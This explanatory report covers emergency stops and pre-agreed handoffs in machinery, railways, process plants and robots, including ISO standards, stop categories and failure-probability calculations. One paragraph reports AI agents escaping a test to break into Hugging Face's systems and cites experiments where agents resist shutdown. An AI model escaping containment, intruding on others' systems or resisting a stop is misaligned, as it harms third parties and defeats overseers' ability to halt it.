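# Designing stop mechanisms and pre-agreed handoffs for automated systems

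## Stops and handoffs: the basic ideas

A stop mechanism is the equipment and rules for halting an automated system when something goes wrong. A handoff is the transfer of control or unfinished work from that system to a person, a team or another system. A handoff is pre-agreed when the operator has chosen the receiver, the party that takes over, before any failure occurs, so nobody has to look for one during an emergency. Factories, chemical plants, railways, airlines and stock exchanges have long relied on stop mechanisms and handoffs. Companies that run AI agents (AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision) now need them too.

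Seven steps lie between the first sign of trouble and the return to work: detect, decide, halt, reach a safe state, hand off the work, hold, and restart. A welding robot in a fenced cell shows how they fit together. A light curtain, a row of light beams across the cell's opening, detects that a worker has reached in. A safety controller compares the signal with the trigger, a condition the designers set in advance, and orders a stop. The drives brake the arm, which comes to rest in a safe state, meaning that it harms nobody and can stay as it is for as long as needed, perhaps with the gripper still closed so that the part does not fall. The handoff consists of telling someone that a half-welded part is in the fixture and that the conveyor is still delivering more parts, and leaving the job with that person. While they sort it out, the stop has to hold against every start command. Finally,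 somebody releases the stop by a deliberate act, the reset, and only then gives a separate command to start.

A stop function consists of a sensor, logic and an actuator. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the International Organization for Standardization's standard for emergency stops, divides the equipment in much the same way, into input, processing and output elements. The stop function is complete when the dangerous motion ends. What happens to the half-welded part then depends on people and procedures.

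The steps do not always come in this order. An automated car may try the handoff first, asking the driver to take over within a stated time, and stop only if the driver does not respond. A stop can also happen when there is no danger. For example, a dirty lens on the light curtain can halt the robot with nobody near it. Engineers call this a spurious stop, and the disruption it causes is one reason people are tempted to disable safeguards.

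### A stopped train with nobody in charge

Incidents on underground trains show what happens when a stop has no receiver. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, describes a 2013 incident at Holland Park station in London. An electrical fault in a traction motor filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out between the carriages and onto the track. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that fear had spread because the passengers perceived little or no reaction to the alarm and could see no staff. Ten years later, at Clapham Common, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers let themselves out of a train with two of its six cars in the tunnel.

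On Perez's reading, the alarm worked as designed and the passengers used it properly, but the response failed because nobody told them that the alarm had got through and the doors stayed shut. A stopped train is harmless to people waiting on the platform but not to passengers in a smoky carriage. Someone the passengers could see needed to take charge of the remaining decisions (whether to unlock the doors, which way to lead people out). When nobody did, some passengers made those decisions themselves and exposed themselves to a new hazard, the track.

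### Normal, protective and emergency stops

A normal stop ends the work for a routine reason, such as the end of a shift or batch. It can be gentle because nothing is wrong. Perez notes that escalators on the Washington Metro had a "glide stop" for this, which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The emergency button takes effect at once and can throw riders off balance.

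A protective stop is one that a safeguard starts automatically. ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general machinery standard, describes the devices that trigger it. An interlocking guard is a door or cover wired to the controls. The dangerous parts cannot run while it is open, and opening it during operation gives a stop command. Closing it allows the machine to run again but does not by itself start it, except with one special type of guard. Other devices detect people, either when someone crosses a limit (tripping) or for as long as someone stays inside a zone (presence sensing). *Robot stopping functions*, a chapter in the manual of an industrial robot, explains how an installer connects such a sensor to a safety input on the robot's controller.

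An emergency stop begins with a single human action, usually pushing a red button, to avert or reduce a hazard that has arisen or is about to. ISO's definition covers hazards to people, damage to the machine and damage to work in progress. The function must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode. Once someone has triggered it, no start command may take effect on the stopped operations until a person resets it, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. ISO 13850 also requires designers to build the function so that the person deciding whether to press the button need not consider the effects of stopping. Designers have to work through those effects in advance because a frightened operator has no time to do so.

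In practice, people mix up these kinds of stop, mostly by using the emergency stop when they only want a pause. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 standard for industrial robots (ISO 10218-1), has separate requirements for normal, protective and emergency stops. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, the normal stop is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Some robot users write the distinction into their own rules. For example, Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* calls for a protective stop and an independent emergency stop on every robot system.

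"Kill switch" is a looser term. People who ask for one generally mean a single control that turns off an entire system at once. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act. Perez thinks the term is misleading in two ways. It implies that stopping is only a matter of hardware, when somebody must also have the authority to stop the system and evidence for doing so. It also implies that stopping is binary, a single change from running to not running.

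Under machinery standards, an emergency stop often does not cut all power. ISO notes that auxiliary equipment such as brakes and magnetic chucks may have to keep working throughout the stop. A magnetic chuck holds a workpiece magnetically, so cutting all power could let the piece fly off while the tool is still turning. ISO also says an emergency stop must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or suppressing fires. Depending on the risk, the designer chooses between removing power immediately and removing it after a controlled stop.

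### The machinery standards

ISO arranges its machinery standards on three levels. Type-A standards give concepts and principles for all machinery. Type-B standards each deal with one aspect of safety, such as noise or safety distances, or with one type of safeguard. Type-C standards set detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines. Where a type-C standard departs from the more general ones, the type-C standard takes precedence, on the sensible ground that whoever wrote the rules for robots knew more about robots. The standards that matter most for stopping are these:

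| Standard | Level | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Type A | Assessing and reducing risk in any machine |
| ISO 13850 | Type B | The emergency stop function |
| IEC 60204-1 | Type B | Electrical equipment of machines, including how to carry out a stop electrically |
| ISO 13849-1 | Type B | The parts of a control system on which safety depends |
| ISO 10218 | Type C | Industrial robots |

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) works closely with ISO on electrical matters. A robot cell designer can start at the bottom of the table for the binding detail and at the top for the reasoning behind it.

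Standards of this kind can carry legal weight even though they are not statutes. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the British edition of ISO 13850, describes how this works in Europe. Once the European Union has cited the standard in its Official Journal and a member state has adopted it, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement of the EU's Machinery Directive. The manufacturer must still meet any other requirements that apply to the product.

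ISO began a periodic review of ISO 13850 in October 2025, and the enquiry vote on *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft second edition of ISO 12100, closed that December. The draft extends the standard's scope to the main safety implications of artificial intelligence and machine learning in machines, and to cyberattacks that could affect safety. Under the draft, designers identifying hazards should also consider AI whose behaviour changes over time. The standard would still cover only machines with moving parts, so it would not apply to software that moves money or deletes files with no machine attached.

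### Where the emergency stop ranks

ISO 12100 sets the order in which designers should reduce risk. It assumes that a hazard on a machine will sooner or later harm someone if nobody takes measures against it, and it says that a clean accident record is no evidence of low risk. The designer first determines the limits of the machine, including how people will predictably misuse it, then identifies the hazards and estimates the risk of each, which is the probability of harm combined with its severity. If the risk is too high, the designer works through three steps in a fixed order.

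The first step in making a machine safe is inherently safe design. If a robot arm could crush a hand against a steel frame, the designer can move the frame away or choose a drive too weak to injure anyone. If that is impossible or not enough, the next step is safeguarding, with fences, interlocked doors and light curtains. The last step is to give users information through warning signs, signals and the instruction handbook. The order reflects how reliably each measure works in practice. A wide gap between arm and frame keeps protecting people, whereas guards break or people bypass them, and people do not always follow instructions.

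The emergency stop belongs to the safeguarding step, but only as a measure that complements guards and protective devices. ISO states that it must not substitute for them, so starting a safety plan with where to put the stop button skips most of the work. A light curtain stops the robot whether or not anyone has noticed the danger, but an emergency stop does nothing until a person notices and understands the danger, reaches the button and presses it, which may be too late to prevent an injury. ISO does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk.

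### Perez's four kinds of stop

The red button on a factory machine is a fairly easy case. Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop to show how the problem changes elsewhere, and asks of each kind what stop is technically possible, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts.

An escalator's stop button is an example of a simple stop. The hazard is easy to see, anyone may press the button, and stopping the escalator is generally safe, so the hard part is getting a bystander to act. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and riders passed him. More than twenty minutes went by before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

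A process plant is harder to stop safely because an abrupt halt can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, so the plant needs a sequenced stop. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals under control, and closing the wrong valve first may release them. ISO's rule is that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the stop button. A process plant can meet that rule only if engineers have already built the right sequence into the system the button triggers. Even then, US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators.

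Stops on a railway are networked, and they must also be coordinated because halting one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, when a train stopped on the line, the rear guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and clip small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver.

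Perez does not offer these as a strict ranking, and real systems mix them, so the labels are more useful for naming difficulties than industries. An ordinary production line, for example, has some of the difficulties of both the plant and the railway. ISO 13850 allows for a predetermined shutdown sequence. It also lets designers limit which machines one stop device halts (its span of control) where stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards.

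AI agents require a distributed stop, which is harder still. Different parties have authority over the model, tools, cloud services and users, so halting the activity at one point can leave it running at another, and the agent may act to get around the halt. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later. Companies do build these systems with control divided in this way, but how often agents will resist a stop is much less certain. Perez himself cautions that the laboratory experiments prove agents can resist shutdown but do not show that such resistance is common.

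## How an emergency stop brings a machine to rest

Suppose a worker outside the welding cell sees the robot arm swing towards a colleague and hits the red button. Four pieces of equipment then act in turn: the contacts inside the button, a safety relay or controller, the drive that feeds the motors, and the brakes. On a robot arm the sequence often takes less than a second, and slowing the arm takes most of that time.

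An emergency stop button's contacts stay closed while the machine runs, so a small current flows through them. Pressing the button opens the contacts and interrupts the current, which stops the machine. A severed cable also interrupts the current, so this damage stops the machine instead of leaving it running with a button that no longer works. Contacts can weld shut, however, and a spring might be too weak to pull them apart. Emergency stop buttons therefore use direct opening action, in which rigid parts transmit the push of the hand to the contacts and force them open. The 2006 edition of ISO's emergency stop standard, since withdrawn, explicitly required this and gave a part that does not depend on springs as the example. Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* explains that a stop icon on a touchscreen cannot serve as an emergency stop because it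 has no contacts to force open.

The safety relay detects the loss of current. It usually monitors two separate circuits from the same button, so a single fault is less likely to prevent the stop. If only one circuit opens, the relay still triggers the stop, then blocks a restart until someone has found the fault. In a larger plant, a safety controller, a computer built for this work, does the same job for many buttons, doors and light curtains.

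The relay signals the drive, the power electronics that turn the mains supply into the current each motor needs. On older machines the relay opens a contactor, a heavy electrical switch, and disconnects the motor. Many modern drives instead have a safety input, which blocks the rapid switching that makes the motor turn. Either way the motor stops producing torque (turning force), but the machine is still moving. A fan or saw blade can coast for a long time. On a robot arm, an electric current holds the brakes open against springs during work, so the brakes close when the current stops. They stop the arm and keep it from sagging under its own weight.

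### The rules for the button and the reasons behind them

The rules in ISO (2015) are still current. By June 2026 their periodic review had reached the stage at which ISO circulates a summary of the results, but no newer edition had appeared. A separate standard, IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), covers the button hardware. Its second edition came out in February 2026.

ISO 13850 calls for a single human action because a second step, such as confirming the command, would take time and a frightened person could get it wrong. The action can be crude, and the 2006 edition listed ropes, bars, handles and, for some uses, foot pedals as well as mushroom-shaped buttons. The stop overrides everything else the machine is doing because the running program may be the source of the danger. It does so in every operating mode, since a technician teaching a robot new movements at close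 range needs the button at least as much as an operator outside the fence.

The button latches when pressed, so it stays in. Without the latch, a quick slap would interrupt the circuit only for a moment, and the machine might be free to run again once the hand came away. In 2006 ISO made mechanical latching compulsory. It also ruled that giving the stop command takes priority over holding it, so a button with a broken latch must still stop the machine, even if it doesn't stay in.

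Reset and restart are separate because the person who releases the button may not be able to see everybody near the machine. Under the 2006 edition, reset was possible only where someone had triggered the stop, so if people had pressed several buttons, somebody had to visit each one. For a conveyor with a pull rope along its side, the whole rope was to be visible from the reset point, and the instructions had to tell staff to walk its length and find out why someone had pulled it. The current edition similarly requires the instructions for use to include inspecting the machine before a reset. ISO also notes that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, so a mechanic must also lock off the energy supply before climbing inside.

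The button is red, with yellow behind it. *What colour must an area stop pushbutton be?*, a note from the German safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the reasons as easy identification, visibility and quick access. Colour only works as a signal if nothing else on the machine looks the same. *In Compliance Magazine* compared the American and international rules and found that they agree on the colours, and that the American standard, NFPA 79, reserves the combination for emergency stops. IDEC, which makes such switches, quotes a rule from the 2015 edition of NFPA 79 that neither the button nor its background should carry text or symbols, presumably so that nobody needs to read anything before pressing.

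Someone who presses the nearest emergency stop button expects the machine in front of them to stop. ISO's default is therefore that each button's span of control covers the whole machine. It allows smaller or larger spans as exceptions, even where the only reason is that a wider stop would disrupt production for no benefit. Designers setting these spans must consider how much of the machinery a person can see from the button, whether that person could recognise a hazard by sight, noise or smell, and what hazards exist in adjacent areas. Spans may overlap. In a hall with two robot cells and a shared conveyor, the button at each cell could stop that cell and the conveyor, provided that people at the button can tell what it controls.

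A technician can unplug a portable control panel and leave it on a bench, where its red stop button does nothing but looks exactly like a working one. The 2006 edition warned designers to prevent confusion between active and inactive devices, and the 2015 edition has separate provisions for portable stations.

### Stop categories and drive functions

"Power off" can describe several ways of stopping. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts them into three stop categories. IEC 61800-5-2 defines safety functions for electric drives, three of which correspond closely to these categories.

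| Stop category | What happens | Power to the motor at standstill | Drive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes at once, and the machine coasts or mechanical brakes stop it | Off | Safe torque off (STO) |
| 1 | The drive slows the motor, then power goes | Off | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
| 2 | The drive slows the motor and holds it still | On | Safe stop 2 (SS2) |

Schneider Electric, a manufacturer of electrical equipment, describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop, meaning only that the drive no longer governs how the motion ends. A category 0 stop is simple and works even if the drive's speed control has failed, but it can be slow on machines with a lot of momentum. A heavy spindle might coast for half a minute after a category 0 stop, while the drive, acting as an electric brake, could halt it in a few seconds. If the spindle can injure someone for as long as it turns, it is safer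 to keep the power on for those few seconds to brake it.

A category 1 stop depends on the drive to slow the machine, but the drive itself may be faulty. Safe Stop 1 (SS1) limits the damage in one of two main ways: the drive can monitor the deceleration and cut torque if the motor is not slowing as planned, or it can cut torque after a fixed delay. The fixed delay is easier to build, but a faulty drive could keep the motor running, or even speed it up, until the delay ends. The designer has to set a delay long enough for a normal stop and short enough for that failure to be tolerable.

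IEC 60204-1 and both the 2006 and 2015 editions of ISO 13850 limit emergency stops to categories 0 and 1, which both end with the power off. The person who presses the button usually does not know what has failed. A motor that still has power stays stopped only while its control system works correctly, and that system may have caused the emergency. Once the power is off, a faulty command cannot start the motor. The risk assessment determines which of the two categories to use.

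Power to the motors may therefore stay on during an emergency stop only while it helps to slow them. This restriction does not apply to auxiliary equipment such as magnetic chucks. Category 2 is for other stops, such as a normal stop or a protective stop after which the machine should resume promptly. Under SS2, the motor holds its position while the drive checks that it stays there. If the motor moves beyond a set limit, the drive removes torque, and the stop becomes category 0.

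Safe torque off (STO) prevents the motor from producing torque but does not disconnect it from the supply, so it does not protect an electrician from shock. It also does not hold a load. A lift platform with no mechanical brake will descend if its drive receives an STO command.

### How stopping time fixes the distance of a safeguard

A light curtain protects a worker only if the machine is safe before the worker reaches it. The longer the machine takes to stop, the farther out the curtain has to stand. ISO revised its standard for positioning safeguards, ISO 13855, in November 2024, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula:

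S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the separation distance in millimetres, the shortest distance between the place where the safeguard detects a person and the zone where the machine can hurt them. K is the person's approach speed, which is 2,000 mm per second for a reaching arm or 1,600 mm per second for walking. T is the overall response time in seconds, from the moment the sensor reacts until the risk has fallen to the intended level. DDS is the distance a body part can move past the safeguard before the sensor reacts, such as when fingers slip between two beams. Z is a supplement for other factors. S must be at least 100 mm.

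For the welding cell, suppose the light curtain reacts in 0.02 seconds, the safety controller takes 0.03 seconds and the arm needs 0.45 seconds to brake, so T is 0.5 seconds. At a person's reaching speed, K × T is 1,000 mm. Pilz explains that if the result at the higher speed exceeds 500 mm, the designer may use walking speed instead, as long as S does not fall below 500 mm. Walking speed gives 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm. If fingers could get 100 mm through the curtain before it reacts, and no other supplement applies, the curtain must stand at least 900 mm from the hazard.

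The 500 mm limit matters for faster machines. With a response time of 0.28 seconds and no supplements, the higher speed gives a distance of 560 mm. Because this exceeds 500 mm, the designer may use the lower speed instead, which gives 448 mm, but must then raise the result to 500 mm. The lower speed is reasonable for longer gaps because a person can reach across a short gap but has to walk across a longer one.

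At walking speed, every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 mm to the distance required between the curtain and the hazard. If the robot's brakes wear until the total response takes 0.6 seconds, the required distance becomes 960 mm plus supplements. A curtain installed for the original 0.5 seconds is then 160 mm too close, even though every beam, relay and brake still responds when it should. A check that only confirms that the robot stops will miss this, so somebody also has to measure the stopping time.

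Stopping time can end before every part is motionless. ISO notes that the intended risk reduction is sometimes achieved while machine parts are still moving, presumably because they have become slow or weak enough. A machine can also remain dangerous after its parts have stopped, for example if a laser beam is still on.

ISO limits the formula to people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling. Someone jogging at 3,000 mm per second would travel 1,500 mm in the example's half second and reach the arm while it was still moving. ISO also calls for extra measures where a person can walk through the curtain and stand on the far side, because the beams are then clear again and the machine might restart with the person inside.

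If the cell has no room for the distance, the designer has to change the machine or choose another safeguard. Stronger brakes would shorten T. A door with guard locking keeps people out until the dangerous motion has ended.

Such a calculation is not possible for the emergency stop button because the time a bystander takes to press it, unlike a sensor's delay, cannot be measured in advance. This is a practical reason for ISO's rule that an emergency stop must not replace a safeguard.

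### Industrial robots

A fully extended robot arm carrying a heavy part at full speed takes longer to stop than a folded, empty one, and longer still if it is moving downwards. The 2025 edition of the robot standard, ISO 10218-1, includes safety functions for limiting stopping time and stopping distance. A robot with such a function keeps its speed low enough to stop within the chosen limit, and the installer can then use that limit as the robot's share of T. The standard also has an annex on how to measure stopping time and distance. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few.

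The new standard includes monitored standstill, in which the motors stay powered while a safety function checks that the arm does not move, much as in SS2. It suits jobs in which people and robots take turns in a shared space. The robot waits while a worker enters to load a part, then resumes once the worker has left, which avoids the delay and brake wear of a full power-down every few minutes. The worker's safety depends on the monitoring, so the system must cut power if the arm moves unexpectedly.

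If the arm is pressing a person against a fixture when the brakes close, the brakes will hold it there and trap the person. The robot standard therefore has requirements for moving the arm without drive power, so that rescuers can free the person without restarting the motors.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

All of this assumes that a machine stays where it is when it loses power. A fixed arm with working brakes does, as does a robot on four wheels, but a two-legged robot generally does not. IEEE (2025), a report by the engineering association's study group on humanoid robots, explains the difference using the support polygon, the area defined by the robot's points of contact with the ground. A robot can stand passively as long as its centre of mass is above that area. A walking humanoid keeps shifting its weight and moving its feet, and it stays upright only because its motors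 constantly correct its balance. If it loses power, it can fall onto someone nearby.

A category 0 stop can therefore cause the harm it was supposed to prevent. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that the robot's fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Synapticon's *HUMANOID ROBOTS EXPERT TALK* makes the same point about safe torque off, under the slogan "stop is not safety". Synapticon is promoting its own products, but the point follows from the mechanics. RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a German university project, describes a similar problem with brakes. If the joints lock suddenly, the robot becomes a rigid upright pendulum and still tips over.

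IEEE sketched a scale of possible responses to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power, as an example for future standards:

- At level 0, power to every component goes at once.
- At level 1, brakes absorb the robot's energy.
- At level 2, the robot curls up to make itself smaller and to cover dangerous surfaces, whatever is around it.
- At level 3, it surveys its surroundings and moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can. A sub-level adds enough reserve power in the joints to do this after the main supply has failed.
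- At level 4, the robot always moves in such a way that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone, for example by keeping a posture from which it would fall away from people.

Levels 2 and 3 resemble a category 1 stop, with the robot kneeling or sitting down before its power is cut. That would fit ISO 13850's requirement that a stop create no additional hazards. But the robot needs its battery, joints and balance software to get down safely, and level 3 also needs its cameras and planning software. If faulty balance software caused the emergency, the robot may fall uncontrollably instead. Level 4 avoids this dependence at the moment of failure, but only by restricting how the robot moves near people during ordinary work.

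Standards for robots that need active control to stay balanced are still being written. In a proposal for a new standard, BSI noted that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots. ISO now has a committee draft, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". It would not cover robots in homes or public places. For now, IEEE points out, each manufacturer is solely responsible for proving that its robot is safe enough.

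Users have to leave room for a machine to stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the manual for a legged robot, tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre on flat ground and more on slopes or uneven floors. Users also have to allow for the height of a two-legged robot, because one that is 1.7 metres tall can hit somebody roughly that far away as it falls, even if its feet stop immediately.

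## How reliable a stop function must be

A stop function can be broken for months without anyone noticing. Lundteigen and Rausand use the example of a storage tank in their lecture slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. A control system regulates the filling, and if its valve opens by mistake, the tank may overflow. A separate stop function, with its own level sensor, logic and shutdown valve, is meant to prevent that. The shutdown valve normally stays open, so one that has rusted open looks the same as a working one. The fault matters only when the tank is about to overflow and the valve has to close.

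Equipment that checks itself can detect some dangerous failures at once. For example, a controller can detect that a sensor has stopped sending a signal, and the repair may take a few hours if spare parts are at hand. The rusted valve is an undetected failure, which lasts until somebody tests the valve or the plant needs it.

### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

Standards rate a stop function by how likely it is to fail dangerously. Machine builders use the performance levels of ISO 13849-1, which run from a (the weakest) to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and IEC 61511 applies these levels to process plants.

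The right measure depends on how often the function has to act. If workers interrupt a light curtain fifty times a day, a dead curtain will fail to protect someone almost immediately, so what matters is how often curtains fail. ISO 13849-1 therefore counts dangerous failures per hour of operation:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | None |
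| b | 3 to 10 | 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 2 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 3 |

The tank's shutdown valve may have to act once in ten years. It must work on that day, and the chance that it will depends partly on how often somebody checks it. For functions needed less than once a year, IEC 61508 uses the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when needed. At SIL 1 that chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so at SIL 4 it is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

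The emergency stop button fits awkwardly into this scheme. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, explains that ISO 13849-1 covers only functions needed more than once a year and refers rarer ones to IEC 61508. On a well-guarded machine, the button may go unpressed for several years. ISO's emergency stop standard nevertheless lists ISO 13849-1 as a required reference. According to Leuze, a sensor manufacturer, an emergency stop should reach at least performance level c, and a single circuit from the button may be enough. Level c allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours, or roughly one in 38 years of continuous operation. This modest requirement suits a backup measure, but a risk assessment may show that a higher level is needed.

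For other stop functions, the designer bases the required level on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people come near it and whether they could get out of the way. DGUV notes that a hazard justifies the stricter rating for avoidability if it arises too fast, leaves no room to escape or is hard to perceive.

Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists four things that determine the level a design achieves: the structure of the circuit (one channel or two, with or without self-tests), the average time to a dangerous failure, the share of dangerous failures that the equipment detects by itself, and the precautions against failures that disable both channels.

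### The chance that a single channel fails when needed

A channel is a path that can carry out the stop without help from any other. Its PFD follows from two numbers: λ, the rate of undetected dangerous failures per hour, and τ, the hours between proof tests, which are the periodic tests meant to reveal hidden failures. If the channel worked at the last test, the probability that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is small, this is almost exactly λt. The probability therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. An emergency could come at any point along that line, so the useful figure is the average, which is half the final value:

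PFD = λτ / 2

One component that Lundteigen and Rausand use has a failure rate of 2 per million hours and is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Its λτ is 0.0175 and its PFD is about 0.009, or one failure in 114 demands. If the tank would otherwise overflow once every ten years, with a stop function this reliable it would overflow about once in 1,140 years. The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that each test leaves the component as good as new.

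On these figures, a site with 25 such components, each tested yearly, should expect to find a dead one about every second year. By then it will have been dead for half a year on average. Each component passes about 56 tests on average before it fails one, so a manager could easily mistake the tests for a waste of money.

A PFD of 0.009 is just inside the range for SIL 2. If the yearly test slips by two months, the PFD rises to 0.0102, which meets only SIL 1. The figure also has to cover the whole stop function. The stop fails if the sensor, logic or actuator fails, so its PFD is roughly the sum of theirs. If 0.009 is the PFD of the valve alone, and the sensor and logic are no better, the total is about 0.026.

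### Two channels and the failures they share

Adding a second channel makes the stop function more reliable. With two shutdown valves in the same pipe, each with its own sensor and logic, the tank overflows only if both channels have failed. If their failures are independent, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)², and its average over the test interval is (λτ)²/3. For the component above, this average is 0.0001, more than 80 times lower than with one channel.

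Channels often fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish a sudden shock, which disables several components at once, from a stress such as heat, humidity or vibration, which wears them out over the same period. Zio (2025), in a lecture on dependent failures, gives fires, floods, earthquakes and the loss of outside power as examples of shared causes. People can also cause shared failures, as when a technician disables both channels by setting both level sensors wrongly.

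The usual calculation assumes that a fixed fraction of failures, β, disables every channel. These failures act like one extra component on which both channels depend, so the formula gains a single-channel term:

PFD = (λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

exida, a functional safety consultancy, gives the formula in this form. Some versions reduce the first term slightly, to count only the failures that remain independent. If β is 10 percent, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.0009. The total is about 0.001, and roughly nine-tenths of it comes from shared causes. The second channel has made the stop about nine times more reliable, not eighty.

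A third identical channel would lower the PFD only from 0.00098 to 0.00088, because it nearly eliminates the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Halving the share of common causes to 5 percent would lower it to 0.00054 with only two channels. Lundteigen and Rausand find a similar result for a system that needs two of its three channels to work, where common causes with a 10 percent share account for about 87 percent of the PFD. Once a stop function has two channels, money is usually better spent on making them independent than on buying another.

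Independent channels have as little in common as possible. They can run on separate power supplies, with cables along different routes. Zio recommends equipment from different manufacturers or, better still, devices that work on different physical principles. For the tank, one channel could use a float and the other a pressure sensor, since whatever jams a float is unlikely to affect the pressure reading. But with varied equipment, the site must stock more kinds of spare parts and train people on more kinds of devices, which creates new opportunities for mistakes.

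Two channels that run the same program also have the same bugs. Failure rates describe bugs poorly, because a bug causes a failure when particular conditions trigger it, rather than through wear. ISO 13849-1 therefore addresses design errors with rules for development, reviews and testing, separately from the failure-rate calculation. DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 edition has no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

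Estimating β is much harder than doing the arithmetic. Instead of estimating it, ISO 13849-1 awards points for precautions such as separation and diversity, and Keyence gives the pass mark as 65. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study for the Norwegian petroleum industry, derives values for particular types of equipment from operating experience. Such records are a better basis than a general assumption, but joint failures are too rare for a single site to check its own figure. A claimed PFD of 0.001 for a two-channel stop is therefore little more reliable than the estimate of β used to calculate it.

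### Proof tests

Halving the test interval halves the PFD of a single channel, but if the plant keeps running while the stop function is out of service for a test, those hours count as time without protection. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare show that there is therefore a best interval. Ignoring repairs and defects that the test cannot find, it is the square root of twice the test's duration divided by λ. For the component above and a two-hour test, this is about 1,400 hours, or two months. Testing more often than that would raise the PFD.

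Repairs can matter far more than tests. In another of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a stop function has two channels, each averaging one failure per million hours, and a repair takes a month. Hidden failures contribute 0.000026 to the PFD, leaving out common-cause failures. If staff disconnect both channels during repairs while the plant keeps running, that adds about 0.0015, or 57 times as much. Disconnecting only the failed channel adds about 0.00004, and stopping the plant for the repair adds nothing.

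The formulas also assume that the test finds every failure. Real tests often leave something out. For example, a technician may check that the valve starts to move but not that it closes tightly. The 61508 Association (2023) separately counts the failures that an incomplete test misses, since they remain until someone does a more thorough check. Suppose the yearly test misses one failure in ten and the valve gets a full overhaul only every ten years. The missed failures then contribute 0.009 on average, and the PFD nearly doubles to 0.017.

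When a system has two channels, staff can test both on the same day or stagger the tests. If each channel is tested once a year and the tests are six months apart, staff test one of the channels every six months. A shared cause that has disabled both channels then stays hidden for at most six months, provided that staff who find that one channel has failed immediately test the other. Zio includes such follow-up tests among the defences against common-cause failures.

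For an emergency stop button with two circuits, the safety relay can compare the circuits only when someone presses the button, so a contact that has welded shut goes unnoticed until then. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition can limit the credit a designer claims for this kind of monitoring. For example, the comparison has to happen at least once a month to count as finding 99 percent of dangerous failures, and it may earn no credit if it happens less than once a year. Pressing every button monthly and checking that the machine stops is an easy way to keep that credit.

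Electronics can test themselves much more often than people can test them. For a single channel with automatic tests, ISO 13849-1 requires either at least 100 tests for each time the function has to act, or a test at the moment of demand that is fast enough to prevent the hazard. If the equipment tested itself only as often as workers reached into the machine, a worker would be as likely as a test to encounter a fault first.

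### Fail-safe defaults

Another approach is to design equipment so that a failure causes a stop instead of preventing one. The emergency stop circuit works this way, and process plants apply the same principle to valves, calling it de-energise to trip. Air pressure holds a shutdown valve open against a spring, and an electrically powered pilot valve maintains the pressure. If the power fails, the air hose bursts or the controller signals a stop, the spring closes the valve. Perez points out that this is the dominant practice in the industry but that IEC 61511 does not require it.

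Stopping on loss of power turns many hidden failures into spurious stops, which are a nuisance, but staff can at least see that something is wrong. It does not help when a valve has rusted open, because its spring cannot close it. It is also the wrong default where losing power creates the hazard, as with a walking robot. According to DGUV, designers must specify, for each safety function, how the machine behaves when it loses energy.

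Railways adopted the idea early. From 1889, Britain's Board of Trade could order companies to fit passenger trains with brakes that were "self-applying". In the air-brake version, pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, so if a coupling breaks, the pipe opens and both parts of the train brake. Signals use the same idea. A track circuit detects trains by passing a current through the rails to a relay at the end of the section. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the current from the relay, which then sets the signal to danger. A dead battery or a broken wire also cuts off the current, so it has the same effect.

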